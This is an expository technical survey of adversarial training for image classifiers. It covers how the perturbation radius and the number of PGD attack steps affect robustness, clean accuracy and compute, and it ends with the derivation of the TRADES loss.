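# Perturbation radius and attack steps in adversarial training: robustness, clean accuracy and compute, from images to text

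## How adversarial training works, and what the radius and the attack steps control

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resistant to inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. During training, an attack perturbs each example to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, and the model learns from the perturbed version. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and later applied it to language models. The strength of the attack depends mainly on two settings. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change the attack may make to an input. The number of attack steps, K, is how many gradient steps the attack takes while searching for a harmful change.

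The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a change too small to see could switch a network's prediction on a test image, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks trained on different data. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern, computed from the gradients of the image classifier GoogLeNet, to a photograph. No value in the image changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, but GoogLeNet changed its label. According to *fgsm tutorial*, a programming tutorial on the attack, the animal was a panda and the new label was "gibbon".

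Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average absolute value m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with n, and an image can have thousands of inputs. They tested this on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1, its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

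Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects tend to cancel out. Training on it also gives little protection against attacks. In the same work, one kind of neural network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. After training on images with random noise, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

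### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula, which has since become the standard one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, θ the model's weights and L the loss. For each example, the inner maximisation (in brackets) finds the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. E averages that worst-case loss over the data distribution 𝒟, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that make the average as small as possible.

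Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the formula assumes an attacker who knows the finished weights and tailors the perturbation to them. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each small batch of examples, an attack searches for a δ that makes the loss large, and the optimiser then updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at x + δ, as if the perturbed examples were ordinary data.

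Danskin's theorem justifies the second half of this procedure because it shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right gradient for the whole inner problem. But the theorem requires the exact maximum and a smooth loss, and neither condition holds for neural networks. An attack finds a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the true worst case. Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry's tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports that, in practice, training works better the better the attack solves the inner problem, which is the reason to use attack steps.

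### What a radius of 8/255 allows

A perturbation radius only has meaning with a distance measure, which for images is usually the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ε-ball of a norm is the set of all perturbations within distance ε of zero.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ radius of ε lets the attack change every value in the image at once, each by up to ε. Digital images store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels, and a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers keep the original scale and write the same radius as ε = 8.

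The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attack could move a single value by half its range or all 3,072 by about 2.3/255 each. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times that radius. RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and other work, such as *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022), has adopted the same pair.

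Adversarial training assumes that a change within the radius ε leaves the correct label unchanged, but this assumption fails when ε is large. As an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

### One step of the attack

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation, but the attack increases the loss. For the ℓ∞ norm, it works as follows.

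1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, with each entry between −ε and ε.
2. Run the model on x + δ, compute the loss, and propagate it back to the input, not to the weights. This gives one gradient number for every value in the image.
3. Keep only the sign of each number: plus where raising the value would raise the loss, minus where lowering it would.
4. Move each entry of δ by a fixed step size α in the direction of its sign.
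5. Project: reset any entry that has passed ε to ε, and any that has passed −ε to −ε. Implementations also keep x + δ within the range of valid pixel values.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat K times. In one line, each pass computes

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

According to the Kolter and Mądry chapter, a network trained without the random start can learn a loss surface that is nearly flat exactly at the training images and steep right next to them. An attack that always began at the image itself would then follow a misleading gradient.

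PGD uses the gradient's sign for two reasons. If the loss were linear, moving every input value by the full radius in the direction of its gradient's sign would be the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ bound. The sign also makes the step size easy to choose, because each step moves every value by exactly α. Raw input gradients are tiny, so updates that use them need much larger step sizes. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) tuned sign steps between 0.2ε and 2ε, but searched step sizes from 1 to beyond 30,000 for raw-gradient updates. For the ℓ2 norm, PGD rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and projection shrinks any δ longer than ε.

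The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the case K = 1. In its original form, it starts from the unperturbed image and takes one step of size α = ε, which moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range. It therefore relies on the gradient at the centre of the ball to predict how the loss behaves at the edge.

### How K, α and ε fit together

Suppose the gradient sign for one pixel value stays positive throughout, so the attack always pushes the value up. Let ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. The table gives the value's displacement from the original image after K steps, both for an attack that starts at the original image and for one whose random start displaces the value by −5/255.

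| Attack steps K | Start at 0 | Start at −5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2/255 | −3/255 |
| 4 | +8/255 | +3/255 |
| 10 | +8/255 | +8/255 |

A value that starts at the centre reaches the edge, +8/255, in four steps. The other six steps change nothing, because projection keeps returning the value to the edge. A value that starts at −5/255 needs seven steps, and one that starts at −8/255, the worst case, needs eight to cross the whole range.

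An attack of K steps of size α can reach the edge of the allowed region from its centre only if K × α is at least ε. With a radius of 8/255, for example, four steps of 1/255 from the centre get no further than 4/255. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes how some standard step sizes left the effective budget significantly below ε. To reach the far edge from any starting point, K × α must be at least 2ε. A later revision of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used 100 test steps of 2.5ε/100, which cover 2.5ε in total. The now common training recipe of ten steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255 also covers 2.5ε. The original CIFAR-10 recipe of seven steps of 2/255 covers 14/255, which is enough from the centre but slightly short of the 16/255 needed from the opposite edge.

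The ℓ2 case is more complicated because successive steps can point in different directions. K steps at right angles to one another cover a distance of only α√K, so the paper on dimensions set its ℓ2 step to ε/√K.

Beyond this threshold, extra steps refine the search without extending it. The attack recomputes the gradient at each step, and its sign for one pixel can change because the best direction for that pixel depends on the others, which have also moved. If the sign in the example flipped after the fifth step, the value would turn back from +8/255 and finish the tenth step at −2/255. The gains from this refinement usually come quickly and then stop. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and that 100,000 random starts on the same image ended at very similar losses. In the Kolter and Mądry chapter, a small network trained on handwritten digits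 with 20 attack steps had an error rate of 2.83% under a 20-step attack and 2.86% under a 40-step one.

K alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein made this point in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that has become the standard robustness test for image classifiers. Their version of PGD sets the step size α automatically, starting at 2ε and halving it at set checkpoints when, for instance, fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss.

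### What attack steps cost

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the input, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with K attack steps followed by one weight update therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, a rule of thumb from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

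Their measured times are somewhat lower than the rule predicts. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven steps took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long rather than 8 times. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training with two steps took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and training with seven steps took 6.4 times as long.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure training compute in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training iteration takes three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes two units, because its backward pass computes gradients only for the image and not for the weights, and so takes one unit. Ten steps take 20 units. Their recipe also uses TRADES, a loss that adds a weighted penalty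 on how far the attack changes the model's prediction. This requires one clean forward pass for the attack to compare against, then two more forward passes and a double-sized backward pass (four units) for the weight update, seven units in all. The total is 27 units, nine times the compute of ordinary training.

Counted the same way, plain adversarial training takes 2K + 3 units, against three for standard training. The ratio is 7.7 for ten steps, 5.7 for seven and 2.3 for two, and the relative training times that Shafahi and colleagues measured fall between these ratios and K + 1. The nine-fold figure therefore applies only to TRADES with ten steps, and the K + 1 rule is best read as a slight overestimate.

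Increasing the radius ε does not itself add compute, since clipping at 16/255 takes no more work than clipping at 8/255. But if the step size α stays fixed, doubling ε doubles the steps needed to reach the edge. A larger α avoids the extra steps but makes the search coarser.

### Training settings and evaluation settings

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when a stated attack perturbs the images within a stated radius. Adversarial training typically raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 3.5% at ε = 8/255. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy was 45.8%.

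The attacks used in training and testing are chosen separately, each with its own radius and number of steps. The 45.8% comes from testing a network with a 20-step attack after training it against a seven-step attack. Testing the same network with a seven-step attack gave 50.0%, so the 4.2-point difference comes entirely from the thoroughness of the test.

A network trained at one radius ε can be evaluated at any other. Mądry and colleagues found that robust accuracy held up or improved at radii below the training radius. Above it, accuracy declined gradually on CIFAR-10 and collapsed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perhaps because the MNIST network had learned filters tuned to the exact training radius of 0.3. Comparing two training radii requires a common evaluation radius, because any model looks better at a smaller one.

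A measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where the one tried failed. The main danger is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, so the model looks more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues had this problem with their MNIST network. An early version of their paper reported quite good accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 4.5. The later revision corrected this, reporting that the network was far more fragile against an attack that uses only the model's decisions, not its gradients.

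*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists checks that catch many such errors. Doubling the number of test steps should not make the attack more successful, a larger radius should always make it more successful, and a very large radius should reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. The paper also warns against testing only with the attack used in training, because a model can overfit to that attack.

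These definitions leave several practical questions unanswered. How much clean accuracy does an image classifier lose, and how much robustness does it gain, as the training radius grows? Once an attack can reach the edge of the ball, do more training steps help enough to justify the extra compute, and when is a single step enough? Would the same compute help more if used for a bigger network or a larger dataset? For language models, the radius and the steps are also harder to define. A pixel can brighten by 2/255, but text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by such small amounts. We have to define a radius and a step for text before we can ask whether the results from images still hold.

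## What a larger training radius does to image classifiers

A larger training radius prepares a classifier for stronger attacks, but its measured robust accuracy can rise or fall depending on whether researchers hold the evaluation radius fixed or raise it too. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds random noise to each image before the attack step. Increasing the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 raised robust accuracy from 48.1% to 50.2% when the evaluation radius stayed at 8/255. When the evaluation radius also rose to 12/255, robust accuracy fell to 36.4%. Clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack, fell from 80.6% to 71.5%.

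### A fixed test at 8/255

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied only the training radius, using 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255. They trained WRN-28-10, a network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps of 2/255. They evaluated every model at a radius of 8/255, combining AutoAttack with another strong attack, MultiTargeted. They ran the experiment once with only CIFAR-10's own training images and once with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate classifier. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

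| Training radius | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |

The first row gives averages over ten training runs. Those runs varied by about ±0.23 points in robust accuracy and ±1.20 points in clean accuracy without the extra images, and by about ±0.25 points in both with them. For each larger radius, the team trained two networks and kept the one that was more robust on separate validation images. Keeping the better network favours the larger radii by about 0.13 points on average if the variation follows a normal distribution.

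Without the extra images, training at 9.6/255 raised robust accuracy by 1.01 points, more than four times the spread between runs, so the gain is probably not due to chance. Clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points at 8.8/255 and partly recovered at 9.6/255, but this effect is less certain because runs at the same radius differ by about 1.2 points. With the extra images, clean accuracy varied much less and fell by 0.77 points with each increase in radius. The gain in robust accuracy shrank to 0.36 points, about one and a half times the spread, and nearly all of it came from the first increase.

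Gowal and colleagues called the improvement from the larger radius marginal, and other changes they tested helped more. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training added 1.41 points of robust accuracy without extra data, and the extra images added 7.6 points. Replacing the plain loss with TRADES added 1.11 points, about as much as the larger radius did, but raising the radius did not improve TRADES in the same way.

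De Jorge and colleagues tried much larger increases in training radius, with single-step training on a smaller network, PreActResNet-18. Besides N-FGSM, they used GradAlign, which adds a penalty to keep the loss close to linear around each image. They tested every network at 8/255 with a 50-step attack and ten random restarts. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training radius | GradAlign, clean | GradAlign, robust | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust |
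|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 81.90 | 48.14 | 80.58 | 48.12 |
| 12/255 | 73.29 | 50.60 | 71.46 | 50.23 |
| 16/255 | 61.30 | 46.67 | 63.18 | 46.46 |

Robust accuracy peaked at the middle radius, 8/255. At 16/255, both methods had lower robust accuracy and had lost 17 to 21 points of clean accuracy, so there was no reason to choose that radius for this test. Several other single-step methods lost all their robustness at the larger radii, a problem specific to training with too few steps.

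With GradAlign, training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 raises accuracy on perturbed images by 2.46 points and lowers it on unperturbed images by 8.61 points. The classifier therefore gives more correct answers overall only if an attacker perturbs more than 8.61/(8.61 + 2.46), or about 78%, of the images it receives. The same calculation for 9.6/255 with Gowal and colleagues' extra images gives 81%. De Jorge and colleagues concluded that, taking both accuracies into account, all the methods did best when the training radius matched the evaluation radius.

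The same trade-off appears at training radii below the evaluation radius. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, trained networks at radii from 1/255 to 8/255 in steps of 1/255. Those trained at large radii were more robust but had lower clean accuracy than those trained at small radii. The best training radius also depended on the strength of the attack. A network trained at 2/255 did better than one trained at 8/255 against weak attacks and worse against strong ones.

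A plausible reason that training beyond the evaluation radius helps is that robustness carries over imperfectly from training images to new ones. A network that resists every 8/255 perturbation of its training images may resist only smaller ones around unseen images, and a slightly larger training radius would make up some of the difference. Gowal and colleagues did not test this, but they suggested that knowing when larger radii help could be critical to understanding how robustness generalises.

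### Raising both radii together

Clean and robust accuracy both fall steadily when the evaluation radius rises with the training radius. De Jorge and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at eight radii and tested each network at its own training radius. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller sweep with the same type of network in *SORA*, which introduces a single-step method of the same name that adjusts its step size during training. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, at the four radii that both teams used.

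| Radius | Ten-step PGD, clean | Ten-step PGD, robust | SORA, clean | SORA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.34 | 68.29 | 87.85 | 66.86 |
| 8/255 | 80.71 | 51.33 | 79.90 | 48.64 |
| 12/255 | 71.24 | 39.93 | 72.18 | 37.32 |
| 16/255 | 62.11 | 32.22 | 67.66 | 27.12 |

The SORA figures are labelled only by training radius, but they are consistent with tests at that same radius. Teymourian and colleagues also trained N-FGSM at 12/255 and found a robust accuracy of 37.5%. This is close to the 36.4% that de Jorge and colleagues measured for N-FGSM trained and tested at 12/255, and well below the 50.2% they measured when they tested it at 8/255. The two robust columns come from different test attacks (50 steps with restarts for PGD training, ten steps for SORA), so small differences between them mean little.

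In the full PGD sweep, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% at 2/255 to 62.1% at 16/255, and robust accuracy fell from 79.5% to 32.2%. Going from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered robust accuracy by 11 points and clean accuracy by 3, but by the end of the sweep each further 2/255 lowered both by 4 or 5 points. From 8/255 onwards, the gap between the two stayed at about 30 points.

De Jorge and colleagues trained with N-FGSM at an even larger radius, 24/255, where clean accuracy was 40.2% and robust accuracy was 15.3%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower even at small radii. With N-FGSM, it fell from 69.1% clean and 51.0% robust at 2/255 to 37.9% and 14.3% at 16/255.

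The test also gets harder at each radius, so these falling numbers don't mean that a larger training radius makes a network weaker against large perturbations. The benefit shows up when networks are compared at the same evaluation radius. Teymourian and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks trained at the usual 8/255 across a range of evaluation radii. The N-FGSM network's robust accuracy was 69.1% at 3/255, 44.3% at 9/255 and 14.2% at 17/255. An N-FGSM network trained at 16/255 had a robust accuracy of 29.2% at 16/255, about twice what the first network had at 17/255. But its clean accuracy was 61.2%, against 79.1% for the network trained at 8/255.

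Accuracy can also drop much faster than this past the training radius, as it did for the MNIST network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Accuracy at one radius is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at a larger one.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Part of the reason is that a larger radius makes some useful information unreliable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple invented problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is very small.

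A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, for example, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker with radius ε can move every weak feature by ε against the label, which moves their average by ε too. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the attacker cannot flip its sign while ε is below 1. The table shows how often the average and the strong feature each give the correct label under attack.

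| Attack radius ε | Average of weak features | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

A classifier that must choose between the weak features and the strong feature does better with the weak features up to a radius of about 0.014 and with the strong feature beyond that. Switching to the strong feature lowers clean accuracy from 99.9% to 95%, even though the attacker's changes are tiny compared with the strong feature's values.

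Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on this problem, when ε is at least 2η, a classifier with clean error rate δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. More data doesn't raise the limit, because it follows from the data distribution itself.

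Tsipras and colleagues also trained on full image datasets, and clean accuracy again declined as the attack used in training grew stronger. But with few training images, especially on MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, apparently because the perturbed images worked as extra training data. This benefit shrank as they added more real images and eventually became a loss.

A second cause is that balls around images of different classes can overlap. If two images with different labels differ by at most D in any single value, then once ε reaches D/2, at least one image lies within ε of both, and adversarial training trains the network to give that image two different labels. Balaji and colleagues argue that balls already overlap at 8/255. In their example, the ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird contains images that look like deer, so a network that learned to call everything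 in that ball a bird would misclassify similar deer at test time. These deer images are not in the training set, so the argument is about images the network might see later. Balaji and colleagues support it mainly with pictures rather than measured distances between classes.

Even where balls don't overlap, separating them can take a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves, because a straight line that separates two groups of points may cut through the squares around them. Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks of increasing size at ε = 0.3. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD, while larger networks fitted the perturbed digits increasingly well. A network with limited capacity has to give up some accuracy on ordinary images to resist attacks, and a larger radius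 requires a more complicated boundary.

### When the label is no longer true

A large enough perturbation can change what an image shows. Once ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. Mądry and colleagues used this extreme case to question an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier can reach that accuracy against an attacker who turns every image grey, but the earlier paper had tested only with the single-step FGSM attack.

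The problem begins at much smaller radii. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated it because their projections suggested that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, and they collected the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that it got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the original images. The three people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

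The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 (about 28%) of the 2,629 images that fooled the network were invalid. These made up about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network's prediction matched the wrong class that most raters chose, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The remaining invalid images showed nothing clear.

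Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, and added people's average score on the rest. This gave 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling for networks. Their figure of about 10% human error comes from this estimate and is different from the 28%. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

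The study was small, and the three people were not independent of the research. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes them easy to misread. The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one. As networks improve, a larger share of successful attacks may therefore change the image's content.

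In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that training attacks, like test attacks, can create invalid images, so a network trained at 8/255 learns from some examples with wrong labels. Larger training radii should make such examples more common. A sensible radius therefore depends on the images. Researchers use ε = 0.3 for MNIST's high-contrast digits, more than nine times 8/255. But Teymourian and colleagues lowered the radius to 3/255 for greyscale images of kidney cells, to avoid changing what the images showed.

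### A separate radius for each image

A single radius of 8/255 may be too large for some images and smaller than it could be for others. Balaji and colleagues tried to give each training image its own radius, as large as possible without crossing into another class. The right radii are unknown in advance, so their method adjusts them during training.

1. For the first few epochs (passes through the training data), usually ten on CIFAR, train with the same radius for every image. Without this warm-up, the untrained network's random predictions would make the radii shrink rapidly.
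2. After that, attack each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still gives the correct label, use the larger radius.
3. If it fails, attack at the current radius. Keep that radius if the network succeeds, and reduce it slightly if it fails again.
4. Average the result with the image's previous radius, so that it changes gradually.
5. Train on the image perturbed within its new radius. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, train on that instead.

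As written, this takes up to three attacks per image, compared with one for ordinary adversarial training. Balaji and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 and tested both with a 1,000-step attack at the same radius. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, per-image radius | Robust, fixed radius | Robust, per-image radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
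| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

Giving each image its own radius raised clean accuracy by 4.1 and 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.8 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points in three of these cases and rose in the fourth. On both datasets, this was a better trade-off than using a smaller radius for all images. Balaji and colleagues plotted clean against robust accuracy for networks trained at fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255, and the per-image networks lay beyond that curve. The images that received small radii also tended to look ambiguous to people, which fits the idea that they lie near a class boundary.

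However, the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 became more vulnerable to attacks built on a separately trained copy, with accuracy falling from 62.8% to 58.2%. The results on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, are harder to interpret. The baseline was a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed radius of 16/255. Per-image radii raised its clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% and its accuracy against attacks of radius 8/255 from 49.1% to 54.6%, but lowered its accuracy at 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%. A smaller fixed radius would probably also help against weak attacks and hurt against strong ones, so a comparison with a single baseline can't show how much of the change came from varying the radius between images.

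*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two other methods for choosing the radii. Max-Margin Adversarial training looks for the radius that gives each correctly classified image the largest margin, and trains on misclassified images by reducing their ordinary classification loss. Customized Adversarial Training also adapts the perturbation to each image, and it softens the training label by giving some probability to other classes, depending on the size of the perturbation. This is meant to address the problem of invalid labels, since a heavily perturbed bird may no longer be clearly a bird.

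*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) applies similar ideas to single-step training, which takes little compute. Its method ranks the images in each training batch by the network's confidence and sets each image's radius from its rank, whereas earlier methods used 8/255 for every image. It also adjusts the training labels according to the radius and whether the network misclassified the perturbed image, so that training does not reinforce the network's errors.

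SORA varies the size of the perturbation without assigning a radius to each image. It sets a maximum step size, up to 2ε, from an estimate of the loss's curvature, and draws a random step between zero and that maximum for every value in the image. Because SORA starts from a random point in the ε-ball and does not project back into it, a value can move by as much as 3ε. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout training, so adapting the step mattered little. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue, it kept changing the step, and when Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive rule, robust accuracy fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

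## TRADES: weighting robustness against clean accuracy at a fixed radius

Changing the training radius balances robustness against clean accuracy only indirectly, because it changes the attack and not the importance of resisting it. TRADES keeps the radius fixed and gives robustness an explicit weight in the training loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives the method by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts.

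### Splitting the robust error

Suppose a classifier assigns each input x to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score f(x). Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues use three error rates.

- The natural error is the probability that the classifier mislabels an unperturbed input, or one minus the clean accuracy.
- The boundary error is the probability that it labels an input correctly but a perturbation within ε can carry that input across the decision boundary.
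- The robust error is the probability that it mislabels the input or some perturbed version within ε.

An input that fails under attack was either wrong from the start, or right but within reach of the boundary. It can't be both, so the two parts add up exactly:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Zhang and colleagues use an invented problem to show that lowering one part of the robust error can raise the other. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. Numbers from 0 to 0.1 are labeled negative, and numbers from 0.1 to 0.2 are labeled positive. A classifier that has learned every stripe has a natural error of 0. But every number lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the opposite label, so an attacker with that radius can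 always change the prediction, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no decision boundary, so it is wrong on half the inputs with or without an attack, and its natural and robust errors are both 1/2.

This result depends on the radius matching the stripe width. Ten stripes have nine edges between them, and an attacker limited to 0.025 can flip only the inputs within 0.025 of an edge. The striped classifier's boundary error is therefore 9 × 2 × 0.025 = 0.45, and the striped classifier beats the constant one even under attack. At the full radius of 0.1, the attacker also moves inputs into stripes where their original label is no longer correct.

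### From the bound to the loss

Training can't minimise these error rates directly. An error rate doesn't change when the weights change slightly, except at the moment a prediction flips, so its gradient is almost always zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a surrogate, a smoother loss φ that is large when a prediction is wrong. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), where a is the score multiplied by the label. They proved that, for any λ > 0,

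$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

The left side is the robust error minus the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. On the right, the first term measures how far the clean surrogate loss is above its minimum. The function ψ converts this excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it leaves the value unchanged. The last term limits the boundary error. If an attacker can move x across the boundary to x′, then f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, their product is at most zero, and φ is at least 1. The term is therefore at least 1 for every input that contributes to the boundary error and nonnegative for the others. The bound holds for any positive λ because dividing by λ doesn't change the sign of the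 product.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no tighter bound of this form holds for every data distribution and every classifier. When classifying handwritten 1s and 3s at ε = 0.1, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

TRADES minimises a version of the right-hand side, without ψ and adapted to many classes. In its usual form, the loss is

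$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big], \qquad \beta = 1/\lambda$$

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two lists of probabilities p and q are by summing p log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero when the lists are equal and positive otherwise.

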